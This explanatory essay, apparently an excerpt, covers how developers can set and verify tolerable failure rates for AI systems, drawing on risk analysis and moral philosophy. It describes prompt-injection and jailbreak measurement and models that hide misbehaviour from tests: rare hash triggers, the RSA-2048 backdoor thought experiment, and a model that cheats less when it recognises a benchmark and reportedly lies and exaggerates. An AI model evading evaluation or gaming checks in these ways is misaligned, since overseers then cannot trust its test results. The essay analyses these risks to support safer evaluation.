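| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Heavy protection of B | Partial protection of both |
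|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either attack would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know which row applies cannot calculate the probability of an attack on A, however good the experts are. Brown and Cox advise choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which here means protecting both. This guards against an attacker with extra knowledge, but sacrifices 60,000 expected lives if the attacker has none.

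Another of their examples is a warning for anyone who ranks attacks on an AI system by how often they have succeeded so far. In an invented record of past attacks, type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B only 11%, so the defender concludes that type A needs attention. But skilled attackers had carried out most of the type A attacks, and unskilled ones nearly all of type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
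|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 50% of 1,000 | 91% of 11 |
| Unskilled attackers | 5% of 100 | 10% of 1,000 |
| All attackers | 46% of 1,100 | 11% of 1,011 |

Type B works better for both groups of attackers, so if the defender blocks type A and the attackers switch, each group's success rate roughly doubles. If a developer's logs show that a certain kind of attack on a chatbot rarely works, that may likewise be because mostly beginners have tried it.

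Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples prove little about real risk analysis. Brown and Cox reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider facts that only the attacker knows, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right on both points, but a counterexample shows that the formula can mislead without showing how often it does.

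Terrorism is also a poor guide to how predictable everyday attacks on AI systems are. RMS, which models catastrophes for insurers, notes that people often attribute insurers' caution about terrorism to its having a shorter historical record than hurricanes and earthquakes. A large AI service may record more attempted attacks in a day than there have been major terrorist attacks in history. Its developer therefore has plenty of data on common fraud but, like terrorism analysts, has little on rare attacks that could kill thousands of people.

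Brown and Cox recommend that governments spend less effort guessing where terrorists will strike and more on helping power grids and other infrastructure withstand or recover from many kinds of damage. For the agent that pays invoices, the equivalent is a daily spending limit.

### Attack success rates

No single failure rate applies to all attackers, so developers report how their models perform against particular ones. An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed within a stated number of tries. Developers often measure it for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

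An attacker's chance of success can rise sharply with repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

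If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%, and 200 would practically always have succeeded. The real figure rose more slowly, probably because some goals were much harder to achieve than others. If goal i has a chance sᵢ of succeeding on each try, the success rate after k tries is the average over all goals of

1 − (1 − sᵢ)^k

Suppose each try has a 35.6% chance of success for half the goals and no chance for the other half. The success rate on one try is still 17.8%, but the rate over repeated tries never rises above 50%, however many the attacker makes. The rate for one try is therefore not enough to work out the rate for 200.

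All 200 attempts in the coding environment failed. If the attempts are independent, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of similar attempts would succeed. This bound does not apply to a fraudster with a better attack.

Later models have done better. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks in coding had a success rate of 0.41% against that model, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. How reassuring 0.41% is depends on whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41% of attempts succeed and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The model is far more secure if 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which attackers succeed after using all 200 attempts.

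In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a very dangerous way around the model's safeguards.

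These figures show progress against the attacks that testers used. They can fall because a model has improved or because the testers were less skilled, so comparing two companies' figures means little unless the same testers attacked both models. An attack success rate also doesn't measure how often people attack, which attackers can change at any time.

### How long it takes to find a failure

Another approach is to measure how much time or money an attacker needs to find a first failure. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, proposed this as a substitute for measuring very low failure rates directly. They wanted to build a system that would never produce one chosen kind of failure, whatever the input.

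They used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, rejected the new sentence if it seemed to introduce an injury to any character. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through. The researchers made the classifier so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Since the first model could write another sentence, the strictness hardly affected quality, and human judges preferred the filtered stories to unfiltered ones about half the time.

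Contractors then searched for injuries that the classifier would miss, and the researchers trained it on what they found. This is called adversarial training. After three rounds of it, the team compared the classifier with the original version:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with a software aid | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the aid | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
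| Injuries missed in about 100,000 ordinary samples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Failures became twice as hard to find, while the measured failure rate in ordinary use stayed the same. This fits the argument that security against attack and reliability in ordinary use are different properties, but the evidence is weak. With only two misses each time, the true rate could have doubled or halved without the test showing it. Ziegler and colleagues noted that the best and worst of their four classifiers differed by a single missed injury in 100,000 samples.

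Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later judged that the work had fallen well short of its target and that the original announcement had been too positive. After publication, one researcher wrote a passage in about 40 minutes in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier's estimated chance of an injury was 0.10%, low enough to pass even the strict setting. In ordinary samples, a person would have needed to read about 50,000 sentences to find one missed injury, or more than 80 hours of reading at ten sentences a minute.

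Redwood also suspected that the doubled times overstated the improvement. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples instead of getting better at spotting injuries in general. Most of those examples were also borderline, because Redwood had asked contractors to make the classifier as confident as possible that a passage was harmless, and vague hints of injury did this best. Redwood did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work, since small models and infrequent retraining could also explain the result.

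Government testers now use the same kind of measure on leading models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of testing. According to the UK government, the time its experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way round a model's safety rules) rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

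Safeguards vary widely around these averages. Davies, a researcher at the institute, gave an example in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) in which safeguards against biological misuse took 5 hours to break and those against other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Davies therefore attributed the improvement to deliberate work on safeguards, and developers cannot expect the problem to disappear as models become more capable.

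A standard can also set a minimum time to a first failure. A regulator might require that skilled testers need an average of at least 100 hours to obtain help with a biological weapon. If testers are equally likely to succeed in any hour, the rule of three also applies here. After 300 hours of testing without a success, the developer could claim an average of at least 100 hours with 95% confidence. The claim would hold only for testers of that skill with those tools, and a new technique could cut the time to minutes.

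A long search also offers less protection when attackers share what they find. If a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find at $100 an hour, it costs $700, or 7 cents per use over 10,000 uses. The developer can raise the cost per use by detecting the jailbreak quickly, so the time to first failure is most informative when reported with the developer's response time.

### When the system itself chooses when to fail

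In all these cases the adversary is a person outside the system. Some AI safety researchers also worry about a model that has aims its developers did not intend and behaves well in tests so that they will release it. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with Filan, Ziegler said such a model could avoid detection by waiting for a clear sign that it was no longer in training, or by misbehaving at random at a rate low enough for tests to miss.

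The random strategy would work because a model is used far more often than it is tested. With a failure rate of one in 100 million, a model would have only a 1% chance of failing in a million tests, but a service with two billion uses a day would see about 20 failures daily. More tests, or the methods for estimating rare failures, could in principle reveal such a rate. Filan suggested that a model might also steer events towards a situation that testers had never tried, and fail there. Ziegler answered that the steering would itself be unacceptable, and that it was up to the model's overseers to notice it.

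A model that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger is much harder to test. Ziegler and colleagues imagined a model that misbehaves whenever a standard scrambling calculation, called a hash, turns its input into a number beginning with 80 binary zeros. They described this as too rare to find by trial and error but common enough to occur in large-scale use. But it would happen only about once in 10²⁴ inputs, which is less than once in a trillion years for a service with two billion uses a day. With 40 zeros, it would happen about twice in three years. A tester who knew about a 40-zero trigger could find an example easily, because calculating a hash takes far less computing than running the model, but it would be difficult to discover that the trigger existed.

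Paul Christiano devised a thought experiment in which a tester knows exactly what would make a model fail but cannot produce it. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees those primes, and then behaves badly. The model can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but a tester would have to find the pair first, so even someone who understood every part of the model could not write an input that made it fail. If a mathematician published the factors, every copy of the model could come across them within hours and start behaving badly.

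This is a serious objection to estimating small probabilities as a safeguard against catastrophe. Each of the two primes has about 309 digits, and a random number of that length has less than 1 chance in 10³⁰⁸ of being either of them. A perfect estimator would give a failure probability of about that size for any mix of inputs people could create today, and the model would meet every ceiling discussed so far. That estimate would be correct for the test inputs but could be far too low for actual use, because the chance that somebody factors the number while the model is in use might be 1% or 10%.

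Hilton's imaginary newspapers could expose a model that waits for the year 2032, because many different newspapers might convince it that the year has arrived. In Christiano's example, only one pair of numbers triggers the flaw, and random generation will not produce that pair. The flaw therefore adds almost nothing to the model's estimated probability of catastrophe, so developers could not remove it by training the model to lower that estimate.

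One possible reply is to let testers alter the model's internal activity directly. They would not need the factors if they could put the model into the state it would be in after seeing them. But the relevant part of the model might be so well disguised that no small change would activate it. A harmless model could also fail such a test. For instance, a model that can predict how a hostile AI would behave might start to act out that prediction when testers tamper with it. Testers could also penalise a failure that could not happen, because some triggers can never occur.

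Testers might instead try to extract the model's own expectation of when its signal will appear, which a model planning to wait would presumably have. But this requires a reliable way to find out what a model knows when it has reason to hide it. Developers with such a method could ask about the plan itself and would have little need for the probability.

The example is contrived, and no known model has such a trigger. But it proves that a model can behave well on any number of sampled inputs and still be certain to fail later.

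### Models that recognise a test

A more ordinary version of the problem already exists, since a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to measure how often it treats its situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, reports that the model internally treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a substantive choice, in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

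The direction matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better, but it may also take more risks if it believes that nothing is real. In the cybersecurity incidents, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that measured the effect for one kind of misbehaviour. Models faced a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

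| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2's measured rate of cheating would have been about a fifth as high if the test had included a line saying that it was a test. Even the 34% measured without that line may be too low, because the model could still have guessed that it was being tested. In a wider set of such tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have loopholes, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exaggerated about as much as Opus 5.5. The threefold difference may therefore be due more to the tests than to a difference in honesty. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very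 tentative.

The effect on a measured failure rate is easy to calculate. If a model recognises a share t of tests, fails at rate f₁ in those and at rate f₀ in the others, then

measured rate = t × f₁ + (1 − t) × f₀

In the worst case, the model never fails when it recognises a test, so f₁ is zero and only the unrecognised tests provide any information. Suppose that f₀ is also its failure rate in real use:

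| Share of tests recognised | Measured rate if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Ceiling supported by 3 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 43% | About 1 in 1,750 | About 1 in 570,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

If a model recognised 43% of tests, the developer could compensate by running about twice as many. If it recognised 99.9%, three million tests would provide no more evidence than 3,000 unrecognised ones. The developer also has to know t, and the tests that a model doesn't recognise may be mundane. A scenario in which an agent suddenly gains access to a weapons laboratory is much more likely to look staged than a request to tidy a spreadsheet, so the measured failure rate could be least reliable for the worst failures.

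Counting failures in real use avoids the need to make a test look real. Developers can also build tests from records of real tasks, which should make the tests harder for a model to distinguish from real use. Neither method would expose a model that fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, since real users cannot supply them yet either.

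## Whether a known number of wrongs may be tolerated

Suppose a developer knows that its agent falsely reports an innocent person to the police once in a billion uses. If people use the agent two billion times a day, about 730 false reports can be expected each year. A person who knowingly made one such report would be doing wrong. The moral objection to tolerated failure rates is that a company should not be free to cause 730 such reports merely because it cannot name the victims in advance.

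Criminal courts face the same objection. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, discusses Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Courts that convict on less than certainty will punish some innocent people, and the officials who run them know it. Huemer argues that if Anscombe is right, it would also seem wrong to set up such a system. Few people would close the courts for this reason, so knowing that a system will wrong some people cannot always be a decisive objection to it. But a society needs courts far more than it needs any particular AI agent.

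### A probability threshold for forbidden acts

Absolutist moral theories forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, however much good they would do. These theories also need a rule for acts that might be of a forbidden kind. If they forbid every act that has any chance of being wrong in this way, they forbid almost everything, but if they forbid only acts that are certain to be wrong, the prohibition almost never applies. The natural compromise is a threshold, say 1%. The theory then forbids any act with a higher chance of being a forbidden wrong, whatever its benefits, and allows an act with a lower chance if it does enough good.

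Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that this compromise leads to a paradox. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, retells their example. Two skiers are heading down different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier. You ought to kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill someone who is unaware of the danger, and you can't be sure which kind each skier is. Suppose each has an independent 0.6% chance of being innocent. Under a 1% threshold, you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

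1 − 0.994² ≈ 1.2%

so you may not shoot both. The paradox needs four premises:

1. Some acts are wrong however good their consequences.
2. An act that might be of this kind is permissible if the chance is below the threshold and the benefits are large enough, and impermissible if the chance is above it.
3. The threshold applies to combinations of acts as well as to single acts.
4. If you may do A whether or not you do B, and may do B whether or not you do A, then you may do both.

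The fourth premise uses Huemer's wording. The phrase "whether or not" excludes cases such as a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if you cut both. Lowering the threshold does not help, because two acts just below it will still exceed it together.

The threshold is also hard to set. Tarsney derives one from a modest principle of rational choice, which is that you should reject an option if an alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of moral and practical value, and more likely to reach at least one. In the simplest cases, this rules out a risky act once its chance of breaking an absolute duty reaches 50%. Tarsney admits that this seems far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person, and leaves room for stricter principles. His argument therefore doesn't support any particular low ceiling, such as one in a million.

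### Replies to the paradox

One reply is to limit the total risk a person may take, so that shooting the first skier makes it wrong to shoot the second. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. If courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was at most 1 in 100,000, a thousandth of the threshold, they would reach a total risk of 1% after about 1,000 convictions at that limit. After a million, they could expect to have punished ten innocent people. If each juror counted only their own past verdicts, an experienced juror would need stronger evidence than a new one to convict the same defendant.

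Barrington's (2023) proposal in *Absolutist AI* to train AI systems with absolute prohibitions faces a similar difficulty. The system would estimate how much wrongdoing to expect from each option, taking severity into account, and round very small amounts to zero. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing one person might round to zero, while the same chance of killing a billion people would not. To stop a system from dividing one certain killing into many small risks, Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the system has taken some small risks. But a system that had worked carefully for years might then have to refuse tasks that a newly installed copy could accept.

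Another reply is to consider each potential victim separately. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argue that the threshold view avoids the paradox if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 0.6% chance of being wrongly killed, and shooting one does not increase the risk to the other, so you may shoot both.

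In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a just war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Alternatively, the soldier can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a threshold of 10% per person, the shooting is forbidden but the bombing may be allowed, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. A limit on each person's risk therefore can't be the only limit, though it could still be one requirement alongside a limit on the expected number of victims.

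Huemer responds by giving up absolute prohibitions. If a certain wrong counts against an act with some large but finite weight W, a probability p of that wrong counts with weight p × W. Two risks of 0.6% then count twice as much as one, and there is no threshold at which the pair suddenly becomes impermissible. However, a large enough benefit could then justify any wrong. Tenenbaum (2017) rejects this multiplication in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, arguing that moral rules apply mainly to intentional acts and that a change in the risk changes what kind of act someone is performing. Driving a truck across a field where children often play is a different act from driving across it in harvest season, when adults strictly keep them away. This view fits how people judge carelessness, but a developer would still need to know how much testing makes a release careful enough.

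### One decision for billions of uses

At one failure per billion uses, a service with two billion uses a day reaches a 1% chance of at least one failure in about seven minutes. The developer is therefore far below a 1% threshold if it applies to each use, but far above it if it applies to the release as a whole.

Tarsney responds to the paradox by arguing that the threshold applies to each choice, and that combinations of choices have no separate risk to assess. Shooting two skiers is two choices, even if a skilled marksman could do it with one bullet. But if the only options were to shoot both with one bullet or neither, that would be one choice, with a 1.2% risk. Tarsney acknowledges that this is extremely counterintuitive, since the same shot would be permissible for someone who could have fired twice and forbidden for someone who could not.

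Tarsney also describes a series of cases that lead step by step from small risks to a known number of deaths. If one person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then a thousand people may each do so independently. It is then hard to deny that one person may take a thousand such risks over a lifetime, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons. In the next case there is also a master button that does the same as pressing all thousand, and in the case after that the individual buttons are removed. Pressing the master button would kill ten innocent people on average and almost certainly at least one. Someone who accepts all this can hardly object if the risks are linked so that exactly ten die. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place for an absolutist to stop is where the master button becomes the only button.

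A developer can withhold a model or restrict some of its uses, but does not decide separately on each of two billion requests a day. If every failure broke an absolute duty, Tarsney's solution would therefore forbid releasing the model. Oddly, it could also permit a thousand hospitals each to run a small risk with their own models, while forbidding a company to supply all of them with an equally safe model.

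Most failures of an AI agent probably do not break an absolute duty of this kind, because the developer does not intend them. Many absolutists accept the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intentional harm to innocent people but sometimes permits foreseen harm that is a side effect of doing good. When an agent deletes a customer's folder by mistake, the harm is a side effect. The doctrine is less help to a bank whose agent freezes the accounts of suspected fraudsters, because the bank intends the freezes and some of the account holders are innocent. Huemer makes the same point about anyone who deliberately harms a person who might be innocent.

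Even when harm is a side effect, the benefits must be large enough to justify it. The most defensible position seems to be that a developer must never build a system to wrong people, and must keep accidental failures below a limit that depends on what people gain from the system. This resembles Paul Christiano's distinction between malign and benign failures.

### Small prior risks or certain victims

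Contractualism, a moral theory developed mainly by T. M. Scanlon, offers a different way to judge a release. Under this theory, an act is right if it can be justified to each person affected, and small benefits to many people do not add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. Contractualists disagree about how this applies to risk. Some hold the ex ante view, that a person's complaint depends on how bad their prospects were beforehand, while others hold the ex post view, that it depends on what happens to them.

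Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out three options:

| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives, each with one paralysed leg |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full recovery and an independent 0.1% chance of dying |
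| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 children recover fully, and 1,000 children known in advance die |

Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 (0.999 × 10) for each child, compared with 8 for Vaccine 1. Frick argues that anyone who cared about only one child would choose Vaccine 2 for that child, and that the same reasoning holds for each of the million children. If a child dies, we can still say that we chose what was best for that child on the evidence we had. We could not say this to the 1,000 known victims of Vaccine 3, so Frick ranks it last. On the ex post view, Vaccine 1 is best, because somebody will almost certainly die under either of the others.

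Users of an AI service are often like children offered Vaccine 2, since each benefits from thousands of answers and runs a tiny risk of a disastrous one. But someone whom an AI agent falsely reports to the police may never have used the service, in which case the developer can't tell them that the risk was in their interest.

Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose between two kinds of attack. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the 25 boxes of extra-heavy glass, disfiguring the hostages and lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's prospects are

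killing one: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62

disfiguring 25: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

so on Frick's view you should let one die. Rüger finds it incredible that painting the boxes could change what is right, and recommends a modified ex post view. The example is powerful, but some of its force may come from the scores. Few people would accept a 1 in 26 chance of death to avoid a disfigurement, although by these numbers they should.

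The ex post view has its own problem when a service has billions of users. Even if the failure rate is very low, someone will probably suffer a grave harm, and if that person's complaint outweighs everybody else's smaller benefits, hardly any widely used technology is permissible. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, raises the same puzzle for anyone who thinks that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of headaches. It seems acceptable to run a tiny risk of a death to spare enough people a headache, but if we take that risk often enough, somebody will die.

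A learned model sharpens the dispute because its flaws already exist when the developer releases it. If a model always mishandles a particular rare medical history, patients with that history are certain to get bad advice when they ask about it, though nobody knows this yet. On Frick's view, their complaint is as weak as anybody else's. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes reducing complaints only in proportion to objective risk, rather than risk relative to what we know. The patients' complaint would then presumably keep most of its strength.

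Frick's view also limits how far ignorance can excuse a developer. Frick considers a version of the vaccine case in which a very expensive test could identify the doomed children, and justifies going ahead without the test on the grounds that there are reasonable limits on what we must spend to find out. A developer who could identify the likely victims cheaply does not have that justification.

### What the victims are owed

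Deciding that a failure rate is tolerable does not excuse the failures. Even if the developer was right to release the agent, the person it falsely reported has still been wronged, and the developer should have the report withdrawn and pay for the damage. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view has trouble explaining why victims of useful everyday risks are owed compensation. If the risk was fully justified to someone beforehand, they seem to have no complaint when it harms them. The ex post view explains compensation more easily, because the complaint is about the harm itself.

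Governments already tolerate some injuries from vaccines and compensate the people who are injured. The United States approves vaccines that it knows will injure a few people, and since the 1980s it has run a fund that compensates them without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. A tax on each dose pays for the fund.

Compensation is cheap when failures are rare. If an agent does $100 of damage once in a million uses, full compensation costs a hundredth of a cent per use. A developer who calls a failure rate negligible can therefore hardly claim to be unable to afford to compensate the victims. But victims can seek compensation only if they discover what happened, and money cannot undo a death.

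### Vision Zero

In 1997, the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. Its supporters deny that any number of deaths is acceptable for the sake of mobility. They also expect drivers to make mistakes, and hold the people who design roads and vehicles responsible for making those mistakes survivable. Swedish engineers have put cable barriers between opposing lanes and replaced many junctions with roundabouts.

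Road deaths in Sweden fell from about 540 in 1997 to about 220 in 2019. Sweden had aimed for no more than 270 by 2007 but recorded about 470 that year. Deaths in Great Britain fell by about half between 1997 and 2019 without a national goal of zero, so Vision Zero probably explains only part of Sweden's decline.

Some critics call the goal of eliminating road deaths irrational because nobody can achieve it. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, objected in 1999 that pursuing it could cost so much that a country would have less to spend on preventing other deaths, and overall mortality might rise. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues defended the goal in 2007, arguing that an unattainable goal can still be rational if people can measure their progress and if it motivates them to get closer. This answers the charge of irrationality, but Elvik's objection still applies whenever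 saving another life on the roads costs more than saving one elsewhere.

An AI developer could likewise keep zero harm as the goal and use ceilings on the failure rate as interim targets. It might accept 1 wrong refund in 10,000 this year and 1 in 20,000 next year, while investigating the cause of each error. Elvik's objection would apply here too, since engineers who spend a year eliminating the last few wrong refunds are not working on more dangerous failures.

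### As low as reasonably practicable

A ceiling on failures gives a developer no reason to improve a system that already meets it. If the ceiling is one failure in 10,000 tasks and the system fails once in 12,000, the developer may stop there, even if the next improvement would take almost no effort.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, a standard engineers call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel, the Court of Appeal said that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Britain's safety regulator also generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable. It expects employers below those limits to keep reducing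 the risk while it is reasonably practicable.

Suppose an agent deletes a folder worth $1,000 once in a million tasks and handles 100 million tasks a year. The expected damage is $100,000 a year. A confirmation step would halve it. A developer who simply weighed costs against benefits would pay up to $50,000 a year for the step. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the developer would have to pay up to $150,000 a year.

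One objection is that developers know their own costs best and have a reason to exaggerate them. British law partly addresses this by making an accused employer prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. AI also changes quickly, so a safeguard that is too expensive now may become affordable within months. A developer would have to repeat the assessment often, at least with every new model.

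### When failures fall on one group

A low average failure rate can hide a high rate for a few people. Suppose 1% of an agent's uses come from speakers of a minority language, for whom it fails once in 1,000 uses, while for everyone else it fails once in 100,000. The overall rate is

0.01 × 10⁻³ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

or 1 in 50,000. The agent easily meets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, although the minority's failure rate is ten times that ceiling and a hundred times everybody else's. If the developer knows this, the minority resembles the doomed children of Vaccine 3. The developer cannot tell them that they faced the same small risk as everyone else.

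A prohibition on discrimination would not necessarily prevent an AI system from failing some groups more often than others. Barrington suggests an absolute constraint against acts whose expected value depends on someone's group membership. But an agent that never considers a user's language in its decisions could still misunderstand some languages more often than others.

The remedy is to set a separate ceiling on the failure rate for each group. This is better than requiring equal failure rates, because a developer could meet that requirement by making the agent worse for the majority. However, checking a ceiling can take many tests. By the rule of three, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the developer needs that many in the minority language alone.

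Somebody also has to choose which groups to test. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a user is over 70 or uses a screen reader, produce 1,024 combinations, and testing them all would require about 31 million clean tests. Most developers will test fewer groups, and may first learn from user complaints that they have missed one.
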